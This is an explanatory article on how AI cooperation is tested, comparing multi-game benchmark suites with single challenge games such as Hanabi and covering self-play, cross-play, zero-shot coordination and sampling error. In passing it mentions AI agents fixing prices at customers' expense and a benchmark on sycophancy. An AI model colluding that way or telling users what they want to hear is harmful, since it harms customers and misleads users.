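# Testing cooperation in AI: benchmark suites compared with single challenge games

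## What a test of cooperation measures

Agents cooperate when they find ways to leave each other better off than they would be acting separately. Researchers usually use games to test whether AI systems can cooperate, because a game has fixed rules and a score, and a computer can run it thousands of times. In this setting, an agent is a program that observes the game and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule, usually learned, that it uses to choose them.

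Some researchers test cooperation with a challenge game, a single demanding game adopted as a shared test. Others assemble a benchmark suite, a set of games or situations scored under one protocol. Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and use a limited number of hints to build shared stacks. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven European powers negotiate alliances, then move simultaneously and may break their agreements. Overcooked is a video game in which players prepare and deliver dishes together in a cramped kitchen. Melting Pot is a suite of multiplayer games that pairs trained agents with players they did not meet in training. Concordia is a software library in which agents built on language models talk and act in situations described in text.

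A good result in any of these tests shows that an agent cooperated with certain partners in a certain game. The kind of game partly determines how much more the result shows.

### Common interest, mixed motives and pure conflict

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorts games by how far the players' interests agree. At one end are common-interest games, in which whatever benefits one player benefits all. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) applies a small example from the philosopher David Lewis to two drivers, who each pick a side of the road. Both receive 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. In each cell below, the first number is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's.

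| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The best-known case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, here with the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

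A gains an extra 0.5 by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. If both defect for this reason, each gets 0, although each would have got 1 if both had cooperated.

Games of pure conflict, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, are at the far end. A game is zero-sum when the payoffs in every cell add up to zero. In a simplified penalty kick, for example, the goalkeeper wants to dive to the side where the ball goes, and the kicker wants to shoot to the other side.

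| | Kicker shoots left | Kicker shoots right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeper dives left** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Keeper dives right** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The payoffs limit what a tester can conclude from a score. The two drivers always receive the same amount, so it makes no difference whose score the tester reports. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the highest individual payoff, 1.5, goes to a player who defects against a cooperator, so a high score for one agent may be evidence of exploitation. The players in the penalty kick have nothing to cooperate about, so their scores don't measure cooperation.

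### Why tests from chess, Go and poker do not carry over

The best-known successes of game-playing AI came in two-player zero-sum games such as backgammon, chess, Go and two-player poker. Many of these programs learned by self-play, which means training an agent with copies of itself. (Researchers also use the term for testing an agent with copies of itself or with the agents it trained alongside.) Self-play training has a sound theoretical basis in games of this kind.

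The basis is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A zero-sum game may have several equilibria, but it does not matter which one a player learns. Write u(x, y) for the row player's expected payoff when the row player uses strategy x and the column player uses y. The column player receives the negative of that, and so wants u to be low. Suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Then:

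u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y)

The first and third steps hold because the row player cannot gain by switching, and the second and fourth because the column player cannot. The chain ends where it began, so all four quantities are equal. A player who uses a strategy from one equilibrium therefore loses nothing if the opponent uses a strategy from another. Game theorists call such equilibria interchangeable.

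An equilibrium strategy also guarantees a minimum average score. A goalkeeper who dives left half the time, at random, averages 0 against any kicker, including one who knows the plan. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that the equilibrium strategies of a two-player zero-sum game are exactly the ones that secure the best worst case. A player who studies a weak opponent may do better than this minimum. But the tester can measure how badly the worst possible opponent can hurt an agent, and this quantity is meaningful and depends only on the agent.

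In the driving game, "both keep left" and "both keep right" are both equilibria. Suppose one laboratory trains a driver by self-play and gets a left-keeper, while another uses the same method and gets a right-keeper. Each driver has learned its part of a perfect equilibrium and scores 1 with a copy of itself, but both score 0 when paired with each other.

Either driver could have done better with no skill at all, by tossing a coin to pick a side, which averages 0.5 with any partner. More generally, Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that outside zero-sum games, players who follow different equilibria can get less than each could have guaranteed alone.

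A driver who keeps left can't be rated until its partners are specified. The same driver scores 0.9 on average in a pool where 90% of drivers keep left, and 0.1 in a pool where 10% do. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about Hanabi, where the value of a policy depends critically on the policies of its teammates. The paper adds that players can agree on an equilibrium and still do badly. If nobody sends deliberate signals and everybody ignores the signals they receive, no player gains by being the first to start communicating or the first to start listening, so the team stays stuck with a poor score.

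### The case for games that permit cooperation

In 2020, when much of the prestige in multi-agent research still attached to zero-sum games, Dafoe and colleagues argued that these games received too much attention. A game of pure conflict between two players gives an agent no opportunity to learn how to cooperate, and they argued that such games are rare. They still saw value in the earlier work. Two-player zero-sum games were a good place to start because they are unusually tractable, and counterfactual regret minimisation, a technique from poker research, later improved algorithms for mixed-motive games.

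As part of their evidence, Dafoe and colleagues observe that the players have some interest in common in the overwhelming majority of the 144 distinct games with two players and two actions each. Such a game has four possible outcomes. If each player ranks them from best to worst without ties, each has 4! = 24 possible rankings, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 tables. Many of these differ only in the order in which the actions appear, and merging them leaves 144 games. *Visualizing 2x2 Normal-Form Games* (2024) gives 78 if one also ignores which player is which.

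In a purely conflicting game, one player's ranking of the outcomes is the exact reverse of the other's. Each of the 24 possible rankings has only one reverse, so 24 of the 576 tables are purely conflicting. They represent 6 of the 144 games, or about 4%.

Every ranking also has exactly one match, so only 6 of the 144 games are pure common interest, the same number as are pure conflict. The remaining 132 are mixed-motive. Taken at face value, these counts favor mixed-motive tests like Diplomacy much more than common-interest tests like Hanabi.

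The count is doubtful evidence about real situations. It gives every payoff table equal weight, but the situations people face aren't drawn at random from those tables. It also leaves out tables with tied payoffs, so the 144 include neither the drivers nor the penalty kick. Dafoe and colleagues believe pure conflict is rare in the real world too, but they give no count of real situations.

The argument about the number of players seems stronger. In almost any contest with three players, two will typically have a reason to work together, if only against the third. This is why Diplomacy, a war game, is also a test of cooperation.

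They also looked at which topics researchers were paying attention to. They sorted the multi-agent papers cited in different fields by subject, using keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" as a rough guide. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), around 10–15% of these citations were to research on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

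Dafoe and colleagues saw the field already turning towards common-interest games such as Hanabi and Overcooked. They wanted mixed-motive games to follow, since problems of trust and commitment arise only there. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two players who understand the payoffs perfectly will still defect if they play once. They can reach the better outcome if one of them can make a binding promise to cooperate if the other does, or if they expect to keep meeting indefinitely and can answer defection with defection. Common-interest games require neither remedy, so a high score in such a game is no evidence that an agent can use them. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, their paper led to a $15 million foundation for work on these problems.

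### Familiar and unfamiliar partners

The left-keeper and the right-keeper follow different conventions. A convention is a shared but partly arbitrary way of acting or signalling that works only if partners follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) uses the same example, Americans driving on the right, and notes that most theories of convention take the alternatives to be in some sense equally good. People can arrive at conventions without discussing them, and so can agents in training. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), a revised version of the kitchen game, agents that had trained together learned to put an ingredient on the middle counter as a message. The message meant nothing with an unfamiliar partner, and some agents stalled completely while others kept delivering the wrong dish.

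Self-play scores cannot reveal this weakness, because the agent's partner shares all its habits, so researchers test for it with cross-play, pairing the agent with agents from separate training runs or different training methods. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used the easiest version to run, training the same method several times and pairing agents from different runs. They reasoned that if separate runs of one method cannot work together, the agents are unlikely to manage with partners from another method, let alone with people.

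The inference works in only one direction, because agents can score well in cross-play and still fail with other partners. If a quirk in a training method makes every run produce an agent that drives on the left, those agents will have perfect cross-play scores with each other but will crash in any country that drives on the right.

Hu and colleagues sought zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner from the first encounter. They illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers, and both receive 1 point if they choose the same one. The levers are indistinguishable, so the strangers can only pick at random, and they match one time in ten. If one lever pays 0.9 instead, the other nine still look alike. A pair who aim for the full point then match one time in nine and average 0.11, while a pair who both choose the 0.9 lever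 get 0.9 every time.

Self-play does not find this answer, since two copies that train together can settle on one of the levers worth a full point. In 30 runs by Hu and colleagues, agents from ordinary self-play scored 1.0 with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. The alternative method, other-play, trains an agent with a partner for whom the interchangeable labels have been shuffled, so the pair can't rely on an arbitrary choice of label. Those agents chose the 0.9 lever both in training and with strangers. A tester who looked only at self-play scores would have ranked ordinary self-play above other-play, even though other-play agents coordinated better with strangers.

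The lever game leaves out the shared cues that people rely on to coordinate. Real levers have positions and colours, and two strangers might both choose the one on the far left. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their setting excludes such cues. They also assume that the partner was itself built to coordinate with strangers, which is reasonable for two careful engineering teams but not for the general public. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) defines the setting precisely and discusses whether it matches the goal of working with humans.

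A related, older problem is ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must work with unfamiliar teammates without prior agreement, sometimes after briefly observing them. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues posed it as a challenge to the field in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* in 2010. Their example is a pick-up football match, where a good player joins strangers, sees within minutes who can defend, and takes whatever role is missing. The teammates need not be designed to work with strangers, or even be aware that they are on a team.

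Letting a player observe its partner greatly changes what a test measures. Suppose a driver meets the same partner ten times, and the partner always keeps to the same side. On the first meeting the driver can only guess, so its expected score is 0.5. After that it can copy the partner and score 1 each time, for an expected total of 9.5 out of 10. A zero-shot test would record only the guess, whereas a test of ad hoc teamwork would record mostly the copying, which is a different skill.

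Stone and colleagues also specified how to compare two agents as teammates. The tester draws a task at random from a set of tasks and a competent team from a pool of possible teammates, then removes one member of the team at random. The first agent takes that member's place and the team performs the task, then the second agent does the same with the same team and task. After many repetitions, the agent with the higher total score is the better ad hoc team player, though only for that set of tasks and that pool of teammates. The tester can widen either one, which Stone and colleagues treat as a way to make the challenge harder. The procedure doesn't specify how wide they should be, so the set can contain a single task, repeated, and the teammates can differ very little.

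## Deciding which claim the test must support

The range of tasks and teammates a test needs depends on the claim its score has to support. A restaurant that wants a robot for one kitchen and one crew can test it in that kitchen with that crew. A laboratory that wants to claim its agent is good at cooperating needs to test it with a much wider range of tasks and teammates.

### Four claims

The games in a test may be familiar to the agent or new to it, and so may the partners. That makes four possible claims. For an agent trained on Overcooked, they look like this:

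| | Familiar partners | New partners |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar game** | It delivers dishes in its usual kitchen with the agents it trained with. | It delivers dishes in its usual kitchen with cooks it has never met. |
| **New game** | It and its training partners do well in a game none of them has played. | It does well in a game it has never played, with players it has never met. |

Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes older results on the game Hanabi. Agents trained on the game by reinforcement learning had near-perfect scores, while the best language-model agent, built on GPT-4-turbo, reached about half the maximum. With unfamiliar partners, the trained agents' scores fell sharply and the language models' did not. Those language models are long out of date, but the size of the trained agents' lead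 clearly depended on their partners.

Readers can easily take a result to support a broader claim than the one tested. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight language models on a task in which agents lost nothing by helping others. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible performance, while the less capable o3-mini reached 50%. Across all eight models, general capability had almost no correlation with performance (0.16). But each group consisted of ten agents running on the same model (self-play), so the experiment doesn't show how o3 would do in a mixed team. With only eight models, the data are also compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, by a standard approximation.

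### A broad method or a broad agent

Suppose a laboratory applies one training method to ten games and gets ten agents, each good at its own game. This shows that the method works across a range of games, but not that any of the agents could play a game it wasn't trained on. The Hanabi agent, for example, probably couldn't make a single move in the kitchen game. Melting Pot is a suite of this kind, since researchers train new agents for each of its games. A high average across such a suite provides evidence from many games for the claim about familiar games and new partners, but little evidence about new games.

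Either kind of breadth can be worth testing. A company that plans to train an agent for one job wants a method that works reliably, while one that plans to release a single assistant to negotiate with whoever it encounters wants a broad agent.

A claim about a method also needs several training runs, because the same method can produce a good agent in one run and a poor one in the next. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained two kinds of neural network 30 times each in a small single-agent grid world, then replayed the saved agents to separate the variation due to the training run, the map and luck during evaluation. Detecting a 10-point difference in final success took about ten pairs of runs. Some researchers instead report a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent "acquired" the task. Evaluation luck accounted for 76% of the variation in that verdict, and detecting the same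 difference would have taken about a hundred pairs. The pilot study had used three pairs. Cooperation tests also have variation from partners, so they are unlikely to need fewer runs.

Language models have made it much easier to test one agent in many games, because they can read the rules of each new game. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval* that designers have to build a rule-based or reinforcement-learning agent for a particular set of rules, so it's hard to say what "the same agent" would be under different rules. Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models in four social dilemmas, the Prisoner's Dilemma and three games with a similar conflict. Every model always defected when the game was played once with no additions. The same models often cooperated when they could sign contracts or hand their decision to a mediator. Repeating the game also increased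 cooperation, but much less when the partners kept changing. A tester who used only one of these set-ups could have concluded that the models were cooperative or uncooperative, depending on which one they picked.

### From intelligence to cooperative intelligence

The ambition to test agents in new games with new partners grew out of a definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and boiled them down to one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also gave it a mathematical form:

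Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program can describe. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

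On this measure Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it excels at chess but can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well. They remark that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no program can compute K in general.

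The formula has no explicit place for other agents. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, gave them one. In slightly simplified notation, their measure of social intelligence is:

S(π) = Σ w(μ) × Σ v(l) × R(π, μ, l)

The outer sum runs over environments, and the inner sum runs over line-ups l, meaning the other agents present. R is the agent's average reward, and w and v are weights. The paper builds up to this formula through two simpler definitions, one that fixes the line-up and varies the environment, and another that fixes the environment and varies the line-up. A challenge game with a large partner pool estimates the inner sum for a single environment. As the paper stresses, the result depends on the weights, and a definition is not yet a test because someone still has to pick a finite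 sample of environments and line-ups.

One definition counts an agent as socially intelligent if it performs well among others, however unsociable it is. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, this definition favours an agent who exploits a cooperator. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) start from Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. They define cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and with a wide range of co-players. They try to exclude exploitation by choosing settings in which an agent does well if and only if it takes up opportunities for mutual gain.

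The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area, instead includes the requirement in its definition, which refers to capabilities that increase social welfare in a wide range of environments. These definitions can classify the same behaviour differently. If two companies' agents fix prices, both companies gain at their customers' expense, which fits a definition based on mutual gain but may not fit one based on social welfare.

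A tester has to say what they mean by "cooperation". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts. The review examined construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the thing it is supposed to measure. About 78% of the benchmarks defined that thing, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. The paper recommends choosing a precise definition anyway, stating what it leaves out, and measuring its components separately.

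### How many games and partners

If the claim is about new games and new partners, the agent can be tested on only a sample of each, and its average score will depend partly on which ones the tester happens to pick. Psychologists and educational testers have a standard method for estimating the size of this effect, called generalisability theory, although Reveron-Fonseca notes that researchers have rarely applied it to reinforcement-learning agents.

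Take G games, P partners and E episodes for each pairing of game and partner. The design is fully crossed, meaning that every partner plays every game. The variance of the agent's estimated average score is then:

σ²_game/G + σ²_partner/P + σ²_interaction/(GP) + σ²_episode/(GPE)

Each σ is a standard deviation. σ_game describes how much the agent's average score varies from game to game, and σ_partner how much it varies from partner to partner. σ_interaction describes the variation due to particular combinations of game and partner, such as a partner who is easy to work with in a cooking game but hard to work with in Hanabi. σ_episode describes the variation that remains when the same players repeat the same game, which comes from luck, such as the deal of the cards.

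More partners shrink every term except σ²_game/G. More episodes shrink only the last.

In this invented example, scores run from 0 to 1, the four standard deviations are 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.30, in the order of the formula, and the tester can run 1,000 episodes. With one game and one partner, the variance is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.00009 = 0.06009. Its square root, 0.245, is the standard error, or the typical distance between the estimate and the true average. That is very large on a scale from 0 to 1, and almost none of it comes from having too few episodes.

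Narrower claims have smaller standard errors. If the claim is only about the games in the test, their difficulty is part of what the tester wants to know, and σ²_game/G drops out. Similarly, σ²_partner/P drops out if the claim is only about the partners in the test. If the claim is only about those games and those partners, only the episode term remains. The table gives the standard error for each claim under four ways of dividing the 1,000 episodes.

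| Design | These games, these partners | These games, new partners | New games, these partners | New games, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 game, 1 partner | 0.009 | 0.142 | 0.224 | 0.245 |
| 1 game, 20 partners | 0.009 | 0.033 | 0.201 | 0.203 |
| 20 games, 1 partner | 0.009 | 0.103 | 0.051 | 0.112 |
| 10 games, 10 partners | 0.009 | 0.034 | 0.065 | 0.072 |

One game with 20 partners is an excellent test of how the agent does with strangers in that game, but a bad test of how it does in other games. Even a million partners would not reduce the error in the last column to less than 0.20. Ten games with ten partners are nearly as good a test of how the agent does with new partners, and a far better test of how it does in new games.

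This depends on the invented numbers. Suppose partners mattered more than games, with σ_partner at 0.20 and σ_game at 0.05. One game with 20 partners would then have an error of 0.071 for the broadest claim, while 20 games with one partner would have an error of 0.202. Whether partners or games matter more is an empirical question that a tester with a single game can't answer, because σ_game can't be estimated from one game. The budget is also unrealistic because it counts only episodes, and designing a new game usually costs much more than running an old one another thousand times.

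Crossing also requires partners that can play all the games, but a Hanabi program can't play Diplomacy. If each game has its own specialist partners, the tester can't tell whether low scores come from a hard game or a bad set of partners. Language models and people can move between games, so they make a crossed design possible.

#### Comparing two agents

Often the tester only wants to know which of two agents is better. If both play the same games with the same partners, any difficulty common to both cancels out. The reliability of the comparison then depends on how much the gap between their scores varies from game to game.

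Suppose agent A averages 0.60 and agent B averages 0.55 across ten games and ten partners. Each average has a standard error of 0.072, but A's lead of 0.05 should be compared with the standard error of the gap, which depends on how much the gap varies. If its standard deviation is 0.05 across games, 0.03 across partners and 0.03 for the interaction, and each agent plays 1,000 episodes, the standard error of the gap is about 0.023, and A's lead is just over twice that. If the standard deviation across games is instead 0.20, the standard error is about 0.065, and the lead is very weak evidence that A is better.

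Educational testers distinguish between ranking people and measuring their absolute level. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay marking, reports a separate reliability coefficient for each.

The gaps between AI models' scores can change greatly depending on how the models are run. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six language models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside software that splits up or organises their work. On the benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, one way of splitting up the work lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 on the same questions. Gringras put the reliability of a combined safety score at 0.251, where 1 would be perfect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879, so the combined score might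 be nearly worthless or quite good. These benchmarks did not test cooperation, but there is no obvious reason to expect a suite of four cooperation games to be more reliable.

### When the games are a poor sample

The formula assumes that the games are a random sample of the games the claim is about. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) states that tasks count as random when they are representative of a larger universe of possible tasks. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues for judging AI systems by their performance on a diverse and representative sample of tasks, and its mathematical argument also assumes independent draws from one distribution.

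Designers of cooperation games have no complete list of cooperative situations to sample from, so they choose games that are interesting, easy to program or already famous. Benchmarks in general have this problem. Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 17.1% used random sampling for even part of their items. The reviewers give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good result on it doesn't predict performance on awkward numbers. Game designers likewise tend to choose games that finish in reasonable time and have a clear score, and many real negotiations have neither property.

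Near-duplicate games are a separate problem. If the agent's scores on any two games in a suite correlate at ρ, the game term becomes σ²_game × (1 + (G − 1)ρ)/G. Ten games with a correlation of 0.8 count as about 1.2 independent games, and in the ten-by-ten design the standard error rises from 0.072 to 0.184. The tester won't notice, because similar games produce similar scores. Someone who estimates σ_game from the suite itself will underestimate it and report a standard error of about 0.045.

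Exact duplicates are easy to find by comparing the starting states of all the maps, as Reveron-Fonseca did to remove repeats. Identifying near-duplicates takes judgement. The 2024 Concordia contest had 14 held-out scenarios, which its designers made by changing the time, place and number of players in five underlying situations. For a claim about new kinds of situation, the effective number of games is probably closer to five than to 14.

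Even a large and varied sample can measure the wrong thing. In Reveron-Fonseca's grid world, a network with memory beat one without by 25 points, but its advantage seems to have come mostly from tracking time. Episodes ended after a fixed number of steps, and a network with memory can count steps. When the experimenter gave a memoryless network of the same size the current time, it came within 3.3 points of the network with memory. More runs would have measured the original gap more precisely without revealing its cause. A Hanabi score could mislead in the same way if an agent wins by counting cards, and a tester can check for this by giving every agent the count.

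### Games with more than one fair outcome

One gap in the usual choice of games bears directly on cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma there is one obvious way to cooperate. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, observe that most of the mixed-motive games researchers study are like this, whereas in real bargaining there are often several good agreements and each side prefers a different one. Their simplest example is a version of a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two friends want to go to a concert together:

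| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Going to Bach together gives the larger total, 5 against 4, but going to Stravinsky together is more equal and leaves the worse-off friend with 2 instead of 1. A reasonable designer might train an agent to aim for either outcome. The two drivers in the previous section also had two good outcomes, but neither driver cared which one they got. Here, each friend loses by giving way to the other.

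*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, reports results for a repeated version of this game. The agents used a form of tit-for-tat, cooperating until they detected a betrayal. When agents were trained to maximise the total score, the two players got 3.97 and 1.01 in self-play, and nearly as much with agents from other runs that had the same aim. Agents trained to dislike inequality got 2 each in both cases. When an agent of one kind met an agent of the other, they never attended the same concert and both got 0, although each had learned a defensible way to cooperate.

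Agents can fail like this even when nobody gives them different aims. In another learning method, LOLA, each agent accounts for how its actions will change what its partner learns. LOLA agents' average payoffs were 2.69 and 1.34 in self-play but 1.30 and 0.70 in cross-play. Separate runs had settled on different agreements. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, however, LOLA agents from separate runs all cooperated with each other.

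Stastny and colleagues also tried a remedy in which they gave agents a set of acceptable standards and had an agent switch when its partner seemed to be following a different one. Pairs then failed to coordinate only if their sets had no standard in common. But an agent that accepts either concert will always end up at the one its stubborn partner prefers. A tester therefore learns more by including both stubborn and flexible partners, and by reporting each player's payoff as well as the total.

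Adding more games of one type to a suite can't make up for leaving out another type. A hundred variants of the Prisoner's Dilemma would bring the standard error close to zero, but an agent that fails at every real negotiation could still get the highest score. If the claim covers bargaining, the suite has to include games in which the players disagree about which agreement is best.

### Measuring properties of agents instead

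Some researchers in cooperative AI doubt that running more standard games is the best use of effort. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, part of an online course, calls the formal definition of a cooperative agent an open research question. It directs students to work that breaks the idea into narrower properties, which are easier to specify, test and train for. Examples are whether an agent keeps a promise when doing so is against its interests, whether it can tell who is trustworthy, and how easily others can exploit it.

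The case for this approach rests on several problems with testing language models. Their training data includes a lot about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so their choices in it may reflect that material more than how they would behave in an unfamiliar dispute. Their choices can also change when the tester rewords the story but keeps the payoffs the same. A model that is bad at pursuing its own interests may cooperate only because it hasn't noticed that it could gain by defecting, in which case a more capable successor might not cooperate at all. Complicated games avoid some of these problems, but a low score in one may only show that the agent reasons badly.

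A tester who studies one property at a time can use many small tasks for each and hold the rest constant. To test promise-keeping, the tester could use a sale, a shared project and a ceasefire, and vary how much the agent gives up by keeping its promise in each. This approach requires evidence both that the agent has the property and that agents with the property achieve better outcomes together. Tests of single agents can't provide the second kind of evidence, so someone has to put agents that keep promises, and agents that don't, into a game with other players and compare the results.

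Choosing which properties to test is also a sampling problem, because the list can leave out one that matters. An agent might keep promises, judge trustworthiness well and resist exploitation, yet get nothing in the concert game because it cannot accept another side's idea of fairness, which nobody thought to test. Full games help catch such omissions. If the measured properties predict that two agents will cooperate and they fail to, the tester knows that the list is missing something.

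## Testing with one common-interest game: Hanabi

Everyone on a Hanabi team gets the same score, so no player gains by misleading a teammate. The game is hard because players must make themselves understood with very few messages. Most of what researchers have learned from Hanabi is therefore about how agents form conventions and what happens when two players have different ones.

### The rules and the reasoning

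The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card it places, up to 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees every hand but their own.

On their turn, a player can give a hint, discard a card or try to play one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points to every card in one teammate's hand that matches it. This uses one of the team's eight information tokens. Discarding a card or finishing a stack recovers a token. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit on its stack, the team loses one of its three lives. Under the rules Bard and colleagues used in their 2019 paper, a team that loses all three lives scores 0, however many cards it has placed.

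Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. This is too few to tell players the colour and number of all 25 cards they need to play, so they have to infer more from a hint than its literal content.

Suppose Ana sees that Ben holds a red 1 and a yellow 1. The yellow stack already has its 1, but the red stack is empty. If Ana hints at Ben's 1s, she points to both cards, and Ben may play the wrong one. So she points to the red card and names its colour. Ben knows for certain only that the card is red, and it could be a red 4. But tokens are scarce, so he infers that Ana most likely spent one on this card because he can play it now. A different partner might take the hint to mean "keep this card for later", and then Ana would have wasted her token.

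Experienced players take this further with a move called the finesse. Ana tells a third player, Cleo, about a red 2, although the red 1 hasn't been played yet. Ben sees that Cleo is about to play the 2 too early. He concludes that Ana must be relying on him to prevent the mistake, so he plays his newest card, which is the red 1. Two cards get played for one token, but only because all three players reasoned the same way.

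### Self-play and ad hoc play in 2019

Bard and colleagues proposed two tests. In the self-play test, one learning method controls every seat, and the researcher reports the best resulting agent's average score over at least 1,000 games. Reporting only the best agent hides how unreliable a method can be. When Bard and colleagues trained one of their methods 50 times on the two-player game, about a third of the runs got stuck below 15 points.

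In the ad hoc test, the tester keeps a pool of held-out teammates. Before each trial, the agent watches a team from the pool play ten games. The agent then takes one seat for a single game, and the tester wipes the agent's memory before the next trial. With three or more players, copies of one teammate fill all the other seats, so a misunderstanding between two members of the pool can't lower the agent's score. Each team gets at least 1,000 trials.

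These are some of the self-play scores from 2019:

| Agent | Type | Two players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAD | learned | 23.92 | not tested |
| SmartBot | hand-coded | 22.99 | 20.25 |
| ACHA | learned | 22.73 | 16.80 |
| Rainbow | learned | 20.64 | 15.26 |
| WTFWThat | hand-coded | 19.45 | 24.89 |

The Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD) tracks what everyone at the table can work out about the hidden cards. Its designers had tested it only on two-player Hanabi and one small artificial game, so Bard and colleagues declined to call it a better method for games in general because it might be "just being good at Hanabi". ACHA, a more conventional learner, trained for 20 billion turns.

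The number of players changes the ranking. WTFWThat was the worst of these agents with two players and the best with five, where it scored perfectly in 91.5% of games. It uses a code borrowed from mathematical puzzles about hats, and a related bot, HatBot, uses a simpler version. With five players, each of the hint-giver's four teammates holds four cards and can play or discard any of them, so each can receive one of eight recommendations, numbered 0 to 7. There are also eight kinds of hint, because the hint-giver can name a colour or a number to any of the four teammates.

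Suppose the best recommendations for the four teammates are 3, 1, 6 and 2. They add up to 12, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 8, so HatBot gives hint number 4. The third teammate can see the other three hands and works out that their recommendations add up to 6. The third teammate's own recommendation must then be 6, the only number from 0 to 7 that brings the total to a number with a remainder of 4. The other teammates work out theirs the same way, so all four get their recommendations from one hint. A player who doesn't know the code would take the hint as information about somebody's cards and could be misled.

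For the ad hoc experiment, Bard and colleagues paired ten separately trained ACHA agents and one Rainbow agent in every combination, for 1,000 games each. Every agent scored 20 or more with a copy of itself, but pairs of different agents scored only slightly above zero. The researchers inspected ACHA agents and found that they used the same hints differently, which explained the low scores. One used colour hints to mean that the partner could discard its fourth card, while another used them to show which card to play. The researchers also tried pairing ACHA with SmartBot, which crashed because ACHA made moves that SmartBot's rules treated as impossible.

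None of the learned agents used the ten sample games, so the experiment measured whether their habits happened to match, not whether an agent could learn an unfamiliar partner's habits by watching.

### Other-play

A year later, Hu and colleagues tried to stop agents from forming such habits in the first place. Their method was other-play, which had found the 0.9 lever in the lever game. It trains the agent to maximise:

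average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the policy, J is their expected score, and φ is a random relabelling of things that are interchangeable under the rules, such as the nine levers worth a full point.

The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable. During training, each player sees them shuffled differently, so a hint about red for one player may be about blue for the other. This prevents the pair from settling on a convention such as "a red hint means discard your oldest card". The numbers aren't interchangeable, since every stack has to start with a 1, so they are not shuffled.

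Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three training runs per design. For each method, they made a cross-play table with one row and one column per agent, and ran 10,000 games for each cell. The diagonal holds the scores of agents paired with themselves, and the average of the other cells is the cross-play score.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
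|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
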